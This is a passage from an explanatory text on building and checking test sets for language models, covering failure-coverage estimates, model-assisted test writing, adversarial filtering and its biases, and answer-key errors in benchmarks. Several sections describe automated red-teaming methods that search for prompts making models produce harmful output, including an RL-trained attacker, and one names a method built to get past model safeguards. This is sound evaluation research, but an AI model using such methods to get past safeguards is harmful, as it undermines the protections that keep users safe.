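The estimate also depends on how finely the tester sorts the failures. It is zero if all 200 go under "ignored a condition", because no type occurs only once, and 100% if every failure counts as its own type. The tester should choose a level of detail before counting, for example by grouping failures that the same change would probably fix.

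*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applies the estimate to fuzzers, programs that test software by generating huge numbers of inputs. It borrows from ecology, treating each input as an animal caught in a survey and each path through the software as a species. In one example, after the fuzzer AFL had tested an image-reading library for 12 hours with 63.6 million inputs, 447 paths had occurred only once, which suggests one new path for every 142,000 inputs. After 24 hours, the figure was one for every 1.3 million, so there was much less to gain from continuing.

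Estimating the total number of types is harder. A common formula adds $f_1^2/(2f_2)$ to the number already found, where $f_2$ is the number of types that have occurred exactly twice. After 12 hours, AFL had found 4,944 paths, and the formula gave a total of about 6,370, which implied that AFL had found 78% of them. After a week, the formula gave a total of 5,408, which implies that AFL had found 91% of the paths in the first 12 hours.

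Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, also count situations that have occurred, but too rarely to support a conclusion. If $P(x)$ is the probability of situation $x$ and $N_n(x)$ is the number of times it occurs in $n$ examples, the blind-spot mass is

$$B_n(\tau) = \sum_{x:\,N_n(x)<\tau} P(x).$$

With $\tau = 1$, this is the quantity the Good-Turing estimate approximates. With $\tau = 5$, it is the chance of meeting a situation with fewer than five examples. Pal and colleagues put that chance at about 95% for both wrist-sensor recordings and a set of 275 hospital admissions, but they did not test language models.

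The idea is useful for a set of test prompts because a single prompt on a topic is weak evidence of how reliably a model handles it. The 95% figure is less informative than it sounds. Pal and colleagues calculated it from observed frequencies, which give situations that never occurred a probability of zero, so it leaves out the probability of unseen situations that the Good-Turing estimate is meant to capture. It means that 95% of the hospital admissions had a main diagnosis code shared by at most three other admissions, which is not surprising with 275 admissions and detailed codes. In another set of sensor recordings, the blind-spot mass rose when the researchers divided the same data into 78 situations instead of 14.

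### Why adaptive search breaks the estimate

The Good-Turing estimate assumes that each failure is an independent draw from the same population. People who write prompts to make a model fail violate this assumption because they choose each prompt in light of the last result, so two writers testing the same model can get very different estimates. A writer who discovers the snail's exception and produces 100 failures with climbing animals has no type that occurs only once. The estimate is then zero, even though the writer may never have tried a coding task. A writer who moves on after every success might record 100 types once each, for an estimate of 100%.

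At best, the estimate describes what the same writers would find next if they continued in the same way. The same limit applies to programs that search for failures automatically. Böhme acknowledges that a fuzzer's results hold only for inputs it can generate. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas similarly argue that the estimate describes users' risk only if the data record how often users ran into each bug. A list with one entry per bug is not enough, because every bug occurs in it once.

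Böhme reports good estimates for AFL, which adapts its inputs to earlier discoveries. But AFL produced tens of millions of inputs in hours using a fairly stable procedure, whereas a team of writers may have 200 failures and change its strategy every day. Even AFL's progress was sometimes unpredictable. Ten minutes into the test of the image library, a related formula predicted that the share of the code AFL had run would rise from 70.5% to 71.7% in the next five minutes, but it rose to 83.3%.

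To learn which failures users will meet, a tester needs a random sample of their requests. Suppose a company grades 10,000 of them and finds 200 failures, including 12 types that occur once. The chance that a user's next failure is of a type not in the sample is then about 12/200, or 6%, as long as the graders recognise failures and users keep asking for the same kinds of thing. If the prompt writers had already found nine of those 12 types before the company drew the sample, only three were new to the team. The chance that a user's next failure is of a type nobody at the company has seen then falls to about 3/200, or 1.5%.

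## Using language models to write more varied prompts

When a team finds a gap in its coverage, it can use a language model to write hundreds of new prompts in a few minutes. But a model that is only told to write test prompts will mostly produce a few familiar kinds, much as a small group of writers falls back on its habits. Researchers have therefore tried to steer the model with a person's choices, a grid of categories or a search procedure.

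### A model suggests and a person accepts

Ribeiro and Lundberg (2022), in *Adaptive Testing and Debugging of NLP Models*, describe a tool called AdaTest, which works in a loop:

1. A person opens a topic, such as negation, that already contains a few tests. Each test pairs an input with an expectation about the output.
2. The tool shows about seven of these tests to a language model (GPT-3 in the experiments), which proposes 25 to 150 more.
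3. The tool runs the proposals on the target model and sorts them by a failure score, such as the probability the target model gives to a wrong answer.
4. The person reads the top few, accepts the valid ones and sorts them into subtopics. The accepted tests become examples for the next round.

Because the tool favours high-scoring examples, its suggestions drift towards failures. One user was testing a program that judges whether comments are positive. The user started with "This is not good", which the program correctly gave no chance of being positive. After accepting a few suggestions, the user reached "I didn't think the eggs were very good", which the program rated positive with 94% confidence.

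Ten people with experience in machine learning used AdaTest and CheckList, the grid-based method described earlier, for eight minutes per task. Not counting invalid tests and near-duplicates, they found about five times as many failures per minute with AdaTest as with CheckList. Another 24 people, who had no technical background, looked for harmless political comments that a moderation program would flag as toxic. They found about ten times as many per minute with AdaTest as with a tool like Dynabench. The second figure is less reliable because everyone used AdaTest after the other tool, when they had already practiced on the topic for five minutes.

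These are gains in speed. Ribeiro and Lundberg also observed that the experts explored a wider range of behaviours with AdaTest, but the failure counts don't measure that.

A *generative annotation assistant* gives similar help to someone writing questions about a passage. The writer highlights an answer, the assistant suggests a question, and the writer can accept it, edit it or ask for another. Bartolo, Thrush and colleagues (2021), in *Models in the Loop*, compared several ways of choosing which question to suggest. They collected 2,000 questions under each arrangement, and three other people checked each question. In the last three rows below, as in the first, writers didn't see the target model's answers:

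| Arrangement | Median time per question | Questions that fooled the model | Time per confirmed failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 57 seconds | 0.63% | 192 minutes |
| No assistant, writing against the live model | 62 seconds | 1.86% | 81 minutes |
| Assistant offers its most probable question | 38 seconds | 0.62% | 145 minutes |
| Assistant offers the question the target model answered worst | 56 seconds | 4.02% | 29 minutes |
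| Assistant offers the question the target model was least sure about | 63 seconds | 2.77% | 50 minutes |

When the assistant suggested the most probable question, writers saved a third of their time but did not find more failures. When it instead suggested the question the target model answered worst, they found six times as many failures but saved almost no time per question, perhaps because more of those suggestions needed repair. Bartolo and colleagues also had the assistant choose its words partly at random, because always choosing the most probable wording produced questions that were too similar.

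### Filling a grid

*Rainbow Teaming* (2024) presents an automated search for adversarial prompts. Most of its experiments look for prompts that produce harmful output, but one looks for trivia questions that a small model, Llama 2-chat 7B, gets wrong. That search sorts questions into a grid by topic, question word and length, and keeps the best question found so far for each cell.

At each step, the system takes a question from the grid and has a model rewrite it for another cell. It might turn a short "who" question about history into a long "when" question about music. A judge model then compares the new question with the one already in that cell and keeps the better one. A question scores well if the small model's answer is wrong when compared with the answer from a 70-billion-parameter model in the same family.

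The search filled 97% of the cells, and its questions had an average score of 0.91. A version that wrote every question from scratch filled 90%, with an average score of 0.79. Some filled cells hold questions that the small model answered correctly, so a filled cell doesn't always mean a failure.

The questions were also less alike in wording, with a *Self-BLEU* of 0.50 compared with 0.60. Self-BLEU is the average overlap between pairs of texts in a set, counted in words and short runs of words. Take "Maya buys 6 apples at the market" and "Tom buys 9 apples at the market". They share 5 of 7 words, 3 of 6 two-word runs and 2 of 5 three-word runs. One common version of the measure multiplies these fractions and takes the cube root:

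$$\sqrt[3]{\tfrac{5}{7}\times\tfrac{3}{6}\times\tfrac{2}{5}} \approx 0.52.$$

Identical texts score 1. Researchers count runs of different lengths, so a score from one paper isn't comparable with a score from another.

A full grid can still contain nearly the same prompt in every cell. In one of the safety experiments, *Rainbow Teaming* reports results with and without a filter that rejects a rewritten prompt if it is too similar to the one it came from. Without the filter, 99% of the prompts succeeded and Self-BLEU was 0.79, because the search kept reusing its most effective prompts. With the filter, 92% succeeded and Self-BLEU fell to 0.42. The added variety seems worth the seven-point drop in success, though the filter can't add a category that the grid's designer left out.

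### Exploring and refining around verified failures

*ProbeLLM* uses no fixed grid. It starts with benchmark questions that the target model got wrong, then repeatedly chooses between exploring and refining. To explore, it groups the questions so far by topic, shows a generating model one from each group and asks for something different. To refine, it makes a small change to an existing question, such as replacing one person or place with another. The generating model can search the web and run Python code to establish the correct answer. A judge model then compares the target model's answer with the correct one.

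The system must also decide which earlier question to build on. Let $N(v)$ be the number of new questions it has already made from question $v$, and $E(v)$ the number of those that the target model failed. If $u$ is the question from which $v$ came, the score is

$$\frac{E(v)}{N(v)} + \beta\sqrt{\frac{\ln N(u)}{N(v)}}.$$

The first part is the failure rate so far. The second is a bonus for questions the system has rarely tried, and $\beta$ sets the size of that bonus. Suppose $N(u)$ is 20 and $\beta$ is 0.5. A question with 6 failures in 10 attempts scores about 0.87, while one with 1 failure in 2 attempts scores about 1.11. The system builds on the second question, even though its failure rate is lower. It uses the same rule to choose between exploring and refining.

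Llama 3.1 8B failed 80% of the generated questions on average across five starting benchmarks. Two earlier methods, AutoDetect and PAIR, produced failure rates of 50% and 41%, though PAIR is designed to get past a model's safeguards. A single trick can produce a high failure rate, so a high rate isn't evidence that the questions are varied.

Five annotators, four of them PhD students, judged 94% of the sampled questions answerable and 96% unambiguous. They judged 94% of the sampled reference answers correct and agreed with every sampled decision by the judge model.

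The remaining 6% of reference answers could account for a sizable share of a model's recorded failures. DeepSeek-V3.2 failed 36% of the questions derived from the MMLU benchmark. If the reference answers were wrong for 6% of these questions, and the model answered that 6% correctly, about one in six of its recorded failures would actually be correct answers.

### Do more clusters mean more kinds of failure?

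The main evidence for variety in *ProbeLLM* is a count of clusters. A model describes each error, software turns the question and the description into an embedding, and a clustering program groups failures whose embeddings are close together. The paper compares the result with clusters of failures on the original benchmarks:

| Target model | Clusters from benchmarks | Average size | Clusters from ProbeLLM | Average size |
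|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4 | 30.3 | 10 | 10.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4 | 60.3 | 19 | 12.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2 | 114.0 | 11 | 13.6 |
| Ministral 14B | 6 | 25.0 | 18 | 10.6 |

For Llama, both methods put about 240 failures into clusters, so the larger number of clusters doesn't come from having more failures. But it could come from the way the system writes questions. The refining step makes small variations on one question, and a clustering program that looks for dense groups will tend to put each batch of near-copies in its own cluster. The embedding also includes the subject of the question, so if a model ignored the same kind of exception in a puzzle about a snail and a question about tax, those failures could easily end up in two clusters.

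Other results in the paper leave the same doubt. When the researchers clustered equal numbers of failures on GPT-5.2's questions and on benchmark questions together, few clusters contained both kinds. That may reflect new weaknesses, or just a difference in style between the two sets of questions. The number of clusters also depended on which model wrote the questions. Gemini 2.5 Flash had 6 clusters when Claude 4.5 Sonnet wrote them and 11 when Llama 3.3 70B did. For the five target models with published figures, between 32% and 51% of the failures fitted no cluster.

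The annotators also saw groups of five failures, four from one cluster and one from another, and picked out the odd one 93% of the time. This is good evidence that the failures within each cluster are similar, but not that different clusters have different causes, since the odd one might stand out by its subject. A better test would be to look for one explanation that covers failures from two clusters, then check it by changing one detail at a time. Some of the 19 clusters are probably new kinds of failure, but nobody can tell how many from the count.

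### What models write without much steering

In *LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching*, Tan, Nam and colleagues (2026) compared 1,477 mathematics problems from a school curriculum with problems that six models wrote for the same 20 units. They removed problems that were unclear, unsolvable or off topic so that these wouldn't make the models seem more varied.

About 49% of the human problems asked students to compute something, compared with 81% of the models' problems. Fewer than 1% of the models' problems asked students to analyse someone's reasoning, and fewer than 1% asked them to connect two representations, such as an equation and its graph. A model labelled the problems, and people agreed with 88% of its labels in a sample.

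Tan and colleagues also measured similarity in two ways. One was Self-BLEU, calculated as in the apple example, both on the original text and after replacing names and numbers with placeholders. With placeholders, the two apple sentences are identical and score 1. The other was the average similarity between embeddings. They then asked the models for 20 problems at a time that "represent diverse instructional values". Higher figures mean less variety:

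| Source of the problems | Self-BLEU | Self-BLEU with placeholders | Embedding similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.39 | 0.60 | 0.35 |
| GPT-5.2, plain request | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.65 |
| GPT-5.2, request for variety | 0.56 | 0.69 | 0.40 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, plain request | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.54 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, request for variety | 0.47 | 0.60 | 0.34 |

When asked for variety, Gemini wrote problems that were as varied as the human ones by the last two measures. Yet across the models, prompts designed to increase variety lowered the share of computing tasks only from 81% to 64%, and tasks about analysing or connecting remained as rare as before. The models had mostly changed the numbers and vocabulary but kept the same kinds of exercise, which the similarity scores did not reveal.

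The comparison is slightly unfair because the human problems come from a curriculum whose designers could see the whole unit, while under the plain request a model wrote each problem without access to the others. The human problems were also written as exercises for students, not to make a model fail. Still, a team that asked a model for "varied maths problems" would probably get a test set with very few problems that require finding a mistake in an argument. The same tendency leads models to write very similar stories from one premise.

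### Why rewarding failure narrows the search

Suppose one trick makes the target model fail 60% of the time and another does so 40% of the time. If a generator earns a point each time the target fails, it scores highest by using only the first trick.

In *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava (2026) measured this effect in a safety experiment. Tava used reinforcement learning to train one model to write prompts that made another misbehave, with no reward for variety. In three training runs, the average distance between the embeddings of prompts written for the same goal fell by 37% to 39%, and the share of near-duplicate pairs rose from under 5% to between 13% and 21%. Over the same runs, the share of prompts that succeeded at the first attempt rose from 4% or less to between 58% and 85%.

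Part of the drop comes from length, since the prompts roughly doubled in length in two of the runs and longer prompts tend to have more similar embeddings. Comparing only prompts of similar length reduces the drop to between 28% and 32%. Variety also rose for a while in two runs before it fell. Tava decided to stop training after seeing that the distance had dropped, which could make the drop look somewhat larger or more certain than it is. Still, variety fell in all three runs, as one would expect from the reward.

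### Rewards for novelty

One answer is to pay the generator for novelty too. A simple version of the reward is

$$r(x) = \text{fail}(x)\,\bigl(1 + \lambda\, d(x)\bigr),$$

where $\text{fail}(x)$ is 1 if the target model fails a valid prompt and 0 otherwise, and $d(x)$ is the distance from $x$ to the most similar earlier prompt. Let $\lambda$ be 1. Another copy of the 60% trick, at a distance of 0.1, earns 0.66 on average. The 40% trick, at a distance of 0.8 because nobody has used it yet, earns 0.72, so the generator now has a reason to switch. Multiplying the two parts also means that a strange prompt earns nothing unless it exposes a failure.

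Tava mentions two methods that reward novelty but tests neither. One is based on curiosity, and the other rewards prompts for differing from past attempts. How much variety such a reward preserves will depend on the distance measure $d$. If $d$ compares wording, the generator can earn the reward by replacing the snail with a beetle and the well with a mast. The mathematics problems show that embeddings don't fully solve this. Basing $d$ on the suspected cause of the failure would be better, but then someone has to identify the cause reliably.

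### Borrowed points of view

Another approach is to have the model write as different people. In *Persona Teaming*, Deng, Kim and colleagues (2025) added this to a search similar to Rainbow Teaming, again for safety tests. They wrote four personas by hand, including a political strategist and a yoga instructor, and had a model rewrite prompts as each one might. All four made the prompts less varied, since a single persona brings its own vocabulary to every prompt. The diversity score (1 minus a Self-BLEU based on single words) was 0.61 without personas and 0.49 to 0.60 with them.

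Generating a new persona to suit each prompt worked better. *PersonaTeaming* (Deng, Jha and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in tests on six target models, generated experts raised the diversity score by 7% and generated ordinary users raised it by 13%. Some of this gain may come only from different wording. Words such as "homemade" and "mom" were typical of successful prompts from a stay-at-home mother persona, and new words raise the score even when they test nothing new. A nurse merging shifts and an astronomer merging telescope bookings would describe the interval task differently, but their requests could still test the same condition about touching endpoints.

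The 2026 paper itself warns that personas fall far short of real expertise and experience and "can at times be fairly stereotypical". People also find it hard to write as someone else. In the AdaTest study of political comments, other raters were about twice as likely to confirm a test when its writer used their own political perspective as when the writer played someone from the other side. Asking members of a group is therefore better than having a model imitate them.

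Personas may be more useful for giving people ideas. Eleven practitioners wrote their own personas and read the prompts a model made from them. All were surprised by some of the results and said they wouldn't have thought of going in those directions.

### Who should do what

People seem most useful at the start, when deciding what the set should include. In the mathematics study, the request for variety didn't list the kinds of task. A teacher could easily write such a list, and a search like Rainbow Teaming could use it as one axis of its grid, so that the model had to attempt every kind. People also know which requests they would make themselves.

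Models are better at producing and testing many variations. An AdaTest user can get 150 suggestions, sorted by how badly the target model did on them, and read only the top few. Few people would write 150 variations on a sentence about eggs, and the one that exposes a failure may differ from the others by only a word or two.

These systems differ most in how they check their answer keys. AdaTest's user judges every test before accepting it, and three other people checked each of the annotation assistants' questions. In the trivia experiment, a larger model supplied the answers, which is risky because two models from one family may share a mistake. ProbeLLM's use of web searches and Python code is a clear improvement, but in the main experiments GPT-5.2 both wrote the questions and judged the answers. ProbeLLM also avoids tasks without a definite answer, so a person still has to check story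 prompts.

For coding tasks, running a known correct solution can do much of this checking. For reasoning problems, a person should solve each question the target model fails before anyone counts the failure. A random sample of the questions it passes is also worth checking, because the model's answer may match an error in the answer key.

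## How prompt selection changes test scores and model rankings

A team that generates thousands of prompts with a model usually keeps only some of them. Adversarial filtering keeps the prompts that a chosen model fails. This makes the test harder, but it also keeps prompts that the model failed by chance or that have a wrong answer key. The choice of filtering model can change which model ranks first.

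### Chance failures

Suppose a team has 1,000 valid prompts. A model always fails 100 of them and solves each of the other 900 nine times in ten, so its average score is 81%. The team runs each prompt once and keeps the failures, which will be the 100 hard prompts and about 90 of the others. If the team runs the same model on these 190 prompts again, the model will solve about 81 of them. Its score on this "hard" set will rise from 0% to about 43% even though the model hasn't improved, because nearly half of the set are prompts it usually solves.

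Running each prompt more than once fixes most of this problem. If the team keeps only prompts that the model fails twice in a row, about 109 remain, and the model scores about 7% on them in a fresh run. If the team requires three failures in a row, about 101 remain and the score is about 1%.

Even the strongest models sometimes fail easy tasks. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested 18 models on 544 prompts that people find simple, arranged in related groups of four. The top five models passed 96% to 98% of the prompts on a single attempt but succeeded consistently across a whole group only 85.8% of the time on average.

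Repeating a prompt word for word won't reveal every accidental failure, because a model may fail only under one particular wording. Li and Ni (2026), in *Measured or Real?*, varied the wording of the instructions and the order of the answer options on multiple-choice tests, then checked how reliably a single combination measured each question's difficulty. Reliability was at most 0.65 for every model, where 1 would mean that the choice of combination made no difference. A team that filters questions with only one wording will therefore keep some that are easy under another.

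### Wrong answer keys

Now suppose that 5% of the 1,000 answer keys are wrong and that the model solves 90% of the prompts with correct keys. It fails 95 of the 950 prompts with correct keys. It also appears to fail all 50 prompts with wrong keys, assuming that its answers never match a wrong key. The filter keeps these 145 prompts, and about a third of them have wrong keys. A perfect model would score 66% on this set.

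More generally, if a share $e$ of the keys is wrong and the model solves a share $a$ of the sound prompts, the faulty share of the filtered set is

$$\frac{e}{e + (1-e)(1-a)}.$$

If 5% of the answer keys are wrong, the share of kept prompts with wrong keys is about 10% when the filtering model solves half of the sound prompts, 34% when it solves 90%, and 84% when it solves 99%. The share rises because a better model removes more of the sound prompts but leaves the faulty ones. Extra runs don't remove the faulty prompts either, because a wrong key produces a failure every time, so someone has to check the keys.

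### Humanity's Last Exam

The best-known test built with such a filter is *Humanity's Last Exam*, which nearly 1,000 experts helped to write. Questions generally entered the exam only if the screening models got them wrong, so the first scores were bound to be low. The University of Sydney (2026) reports that when the exam came out in early 2025, GPT-4o scored 2.7%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 4.1% and o1 8%.

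Scores have risen a great deal since then. In August 2026, the independent tester Artificial Analysis ranked Claude Fable 5 first on *Humanity's Last Exam* with 55.5%, just ahead of Claude Opus 5 with 54.9%. The best score may be higher now, since Anthropic announced a stronger model in November in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

Many of the answer keys were wrong, so these models' scores don't show that they can't answer nearly half of the questions. *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checked all 2,500 questions. Experts judged each problem and answer, and several models attempted each question eight times as a cross-check. The team verified 668 questions without changes. It revised another 1,143 that were faulty but repairable, with two groups of experts independently proposing corrections and other experts settling the final version. The remaining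 689 are uncertain, because settling them would take outside references, unusual assumptions or specialists the team didn't have.

One faulty question described a patient with a complete palsy of the nerve that controls most eye movements. The answer key placed the damage in the reticular formation, but the correct answer is the midbrain. A screening model that answered "midbrain" would have been marked wrong, making the question more likely to be included in the exam.

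The figure of 1,143 overstates the effect on scores, because some revisions changed only the explanation that came with the answer. The table's last two columns cover only questions whose text or answer changed. All results are for questions without pictures.

| Model | Whole exam, original | Whole exam, revised | Changed questions, original | Changed questions, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% |
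| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0% | 38.8% | 14.2% | 48.2% |
| Qwen3-Max | 30.0% | 38.2% | 14.2% | 48.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 7.9% | 47.5% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 19.9% | 29.0% | 8.3% | 43.1% |

The models gained 30 to 40 points on the changed questions and 8 to 12 points on the whole exam. If their scores on the other questions barely changed, about a quarter of the exam's questions must have had an error in the problem or answer.

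After the corrections, every model did better on the changed questions than on the exam as a whole. The filter could explain this, because it kept out easy questions unless their answer keys were wrong. But the uncertain questions may also be lowering scores on the rest of the exam, and the experts could see models' answers while making corrections, which may have favoured the answers that models tend to give. Zhai and colleagues had no figures for the questions that the filter rejected, so we can't tell how much of the problem came from the filter and how much from careless submissions.

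The faults changed the scores much more than the ranking. The seven models finished in the same order before and after the revision, except that the new scores broke one tie. Some gaps shrank, such as Gemini 3 Pro's lead over GPT-5.2, which fell from 7.1 points to 4.9.

### When the ranking depends on the filter

Filtering can distort a ranking more when the filtering model is also one of the models being compared. For example, the earlier model that averages 81% might be compared with an equally good rival that always fails a different 100 prompts. Of the 190 prompts that the original model failed, the rival should always fail only about ten. It would solve nine tenths of the other 180 and score about 85%, compared with 43% for the original model. Filtering with the rival instead would reverse the scores. If both models always failed the same 100 prompts, they would both score 43%, so the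 distortion depends on how much their weaknesses overlap.

*Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (Phang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) compared three ways to build a test that defeats a chosen model, called the adversary model: removing the easy examples from an existing set, altering its examples, and having people write new ones against a live model. All three can make a test harder. The study used 18 adversary models, and stronger ones lowered scores more. The choice of adversary model could also change the ranking of the tested models considerably.

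AFLite, the method for removing easy examples, also kept a disproportionate number of examples that people disagreed on how to label. The comparison between models then depends largely on these disputed examples. This resembles the problem with wrong answer keys, since a model that gives a defensible minority answer appears to fail. The models in the study are old, but there is no reason in the arithmetic to expect the problem to disappear with newer ones.

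The format of a prompt can also reverse a ranking. Li and Ni tested two small models on the 2,365 questions of ARC-Easy, a science test. Llama-3.2-3B led Qwen2-1.5B by 3.8 points when the prompt contained only the question, but trailed by 16.6 points when the prompt began with two solved examples. Averaging the two formats gives Qwen a 6.4-point lead and hides the reversal. Llama's drop disappeared when the examples were presented as earlier turns in a chat, so the layout apparently caused the errors, not the science. A team that used the original two-example layout to collect questions Llama fails would have collected many that it could answer in another format.

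### Choosing and checking the filter

The simplest defence is to filter prompts with models that won't be compared. Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) did this in *The FACTS Leaderboard* for a set of 2,104 factual questions that reflect what users want to know. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro search the web for provisional answers, then kept only the questions that five open-weight models all got wrong without searching. They chose open-weight models because they planned to compare proprietary ones. Three people then checked each question and answer.

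This avoids directly penalising any of the compared models, although a proprietary model may still share weaknesses with the five filtering models. Gemini 2.5 Pro supplied the provisional answers, graded the responses and was also one of the models tested. The human checks should catch wrong answers, but they can't show whether the questions as a whole suit Gemini models.

Cheng and colleagues used Gemini models to filter a separate set of questions that require web searches. In the last step, they removed every question that Gemini 2.5 Flash could answer without searching. That model ranked last of 15 on the search questions and ninth on the factual ones. The filter may have contributed to its lower rank on the search questions, but the ranks could also differ because searching the web and recalling facts are different skills.

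A filter can also favour the models it uses. *JMedEthicBench* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models refuse harmful medical requests, and includes only requests that at least two of five filtering models refused. This might make the test too easy for other models from the same families, so the paper compares those families with three outside models. The outside models averaged 6.17 out of 10, while the Claude and GPT families averaged about 8.8, Qwen 6.27, and Gemini and DeepSeek about 5.6 each.

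Liu and colleagues conclude that the pattern reflects real differences in safety. This is plausible, because a general advantage should have helped all five families. But a comparison with only three outside models could easily miss a moderate bias. Repeating the filtering without one family at a time would be more informative, because it would show whether that family's score falls.

Even if the filter is fair, someone should look closely at the prompts that every filtering model fails, since these are the most likely to be faulty. Parikh and García del Castillo y López (2026), in *ARCH-B*, did this for questions that ask a model to match photographs and drawings of the same building. They ran 2,200 candidates on four models and kept the 1,013 that at most two models answered correctly. Two researchers then reviewed each of these, and 354 made it into the final test:

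| Screening models that answered correctly | Candidates | In the final test | Share kept | Accuracy of other models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 4 | 147 | 33 | 22% | 28.7% |
| 1 of 4 | 256 | 77 | 30% | 41.4% |
| 2 of 4 | 610 | 244 | 40% | 59.0% |

The researchers kept the smallest share of the questions that all four models missed, as one would expect if more of those were faulty. But they also balanced the types of question, so they may have dropped some sound ones. The last column suggests that the screening found questions that are hard for models in general. This result calls for some caution, because the other models scored barely above the 25% expected from guessing on the 33 hardest questions.

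The screening also seems to have kept some questions that models had failed by chance. During screening, the four models gave 565 correct answers in total on the final 354 questions. When only three of them took the finished test, they gave about 645. Different settings may explain part of the increase, but many of the original failures clearly didn't recur.

### Comparing models with people

People who weren't architects averaged 35% on ARCH-B, while the best model scored 84%. The participants may have been less careful because they earned the same whatever their score. Still, many writers of adversarial prompts are looking for questions that people find easy and models find hard, and these questions don't fit that description.

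Sung, Gor and colleagues, in *Is your benchmark truly adversarial?*, propose a measure called AdvScore that takes human answers into account. It uses *item response theory*, the method from educational testing described earlier, which estimates ability ($\theta_j$) and difficulty ($b_i$) together. AdvScore's version adds the question's *discrimination*, $a_i$, which measures how sharply the chance of a correct answer rises with ability. The chance that person or model $j$ answers question $i$ correctly is

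$$P_{ij} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a_i(\theta_j - b_i)}}.$$

Suppose one test-taker's ability is 1 above the difficulty of a question and another's is 1 below it. If the question's discrimination is 3, the first has a 95% chance of answering correctly and the second has a 5% chance. If the discrimination is 0, both have a 50% chance. An ambiguous question, such as "What is a capital of Georgia?", tends to have low discrimination, because a test-taker who knows about both Atlanta and Tbilisi still can't tell which answer the key accepts. Test-takers may answer a clear but difficult question correctly just as often, but the most able will do better on it than the rest.

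For each question, AdvScore combines three quantities:

- the *margin* $\mu$, which is a skilled person's chance of answering correctly minus a skilled model's
- the *disagreement* $\delta$, which measures how much that chance varies among the ablest people
- the *information* $\kappa$, which runs from 0 to 1 and measures how well the question separates strong test-takers from weak ones

The score is

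$$\frac{\mu}{1+\delta}\,(1+\kappa).$$

If a skilled person has an 80% chance of success and a skilled model has a 60% chance, $\mu$ is 0.2. With $\delta = 0.1$ and $\kappa = 0.9$, the score is about 0.35. A negative score means skilled models do better than skilled people.

Sung and colleagues used AdvScore to compare four question sets meant to be adversarial, based on answers from people and from ten models released up to 2024. Their own set, AdvQA, scored 0.31, and an older set of trivia questions, TrickMe, scored 0.13. The other two, FM2 and Bamboogle, scored −0.07 and −0.21, so they were no longer adversarial by this measure. TrickMe scored highest when the researchers included only models from 2020, but its score fell sharply as they added newer ones. All four scores would probably be lower with today's models.

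AdvQA's first place was to be expected, because the project used AdvScore to reward its writers. Part of the gap between AdvQA and Bamboogle may also reflect who answered the questions, since some of AdvQA's human answers came from teams at a live quiz, while Bamboogle's came only from crowdworkers.

The disagreement term, $\delta$, is also a questionable measure of ambiguity. With crowdsourced answers, AdvScore calculates it from the fitted curve, not from the answers themselves, so it can penalise a clear question that only some of the ablest people can solve. If the discrimination is 0, everyone has the same 50% chance of answering correctly, so the penalty and the margin both disappear and the question scores zero. Reading people's answers seems a safer way to find ambiguous questions than relying on $\delta$.

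### Margins of error when prompts share a writer

After checking its prompts and choosing a fair filter, a team still has to estimate how precise a score is. The usual formula treats each prompt as independent evidence. But the experiments by Geva and colleagues suggested that a model's results can differ systematically depending on who wrote the prompts.

The *design effect* corrects for this. If each writer contributes $m$ prompts, it is

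$$D = 1 + (m-1)\rho,$$

where $\rho$ is the within-writer correlation. It is 0 if a model's results on two prompts by the same writer are no more alike than its results on prompts by different writers, and 1 if they are always the same. Dividing the number of prompts by $D$ gives the number of independent prompts that would carry the same information. Here are three examples with a correlation of 0.05:

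| Writers | Prompts from each | Total prompts | Design effect | Equivalent independent prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 5.95 | 168 |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 1.45 | 690 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 50.95 | 196 |

If a model scores 70% on the 1,000 prompts by ten writers, the usual formula gives a margin of error of about 2.8 points, but the corrected margin is about 6.9 points. Asking the same ten people for ten times as many prompts barely narrows it, because the equivalent number of independent prompts can never exceed 10/0.05, or 200. Recruiting more writers raises that limit and can narrow the margin much further.

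When people contribute unequal numbers of prompts, $m$ becomes the total number of prompts divided by the effective number of writers. In the earlier example, ten people wrote 1,000 prompts, but the effective number of writers was about 4.5. The design effect is then almost 12, so the set provides only as much information as about 84 independent prompts.

The value of 0.05 is an illustration. A team has to estimate the correlation from its own results, which requires a record of who wrote each prompt. The correction applies only if the team wants to know how the model would do on prompts by other, similar writers, rather than only on the 1,000 prompts it has.

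Comparing two models on the same prompts may reduce this problem. If one writer's prompts are so hard that they lower both models' scores by ten points, the difference between the models stays the same, so this writer adds no error to the comparison. The relevant figure is the within-writer correlation of the differences between the two models' scores. If that is only 0.01, the 1,000 prompts by ten writers are as informative as about 500 independent ones.

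Paired comparisons can require fairly few questions. For *EuroExec* (Arnal, Denfir and colleagues, 2026), 47 experts wrote 413 questions about European business decisions and graded six models' answers. In random samples of the questions, 100 were typically enough to separate each model from the next in the ranking at a significance level of 0.01. The tests treated the questions as independent, although each expert wrote about nine on average. If the score differences between models had a correlation of 0.05 among questions by the same expert, the tests would need about 140 questions instead.

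Testing two models on the same prompts doesn't help when the prompts are especially hard for one of them, and adversarial writing tends to produce such prompts. The EuroExec writers revised each question until Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 met no more than 60% of the grading checklist, which took about 30 attempts on average. Another Anthropic model, Fable 5, ranked first overall but second on the questions that Haiku had found hardest. The lower rank may reflect weaknesses the two models share, or it may be chance, since that group had only 100 questions.

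### Why more prompts can't replace a second judge

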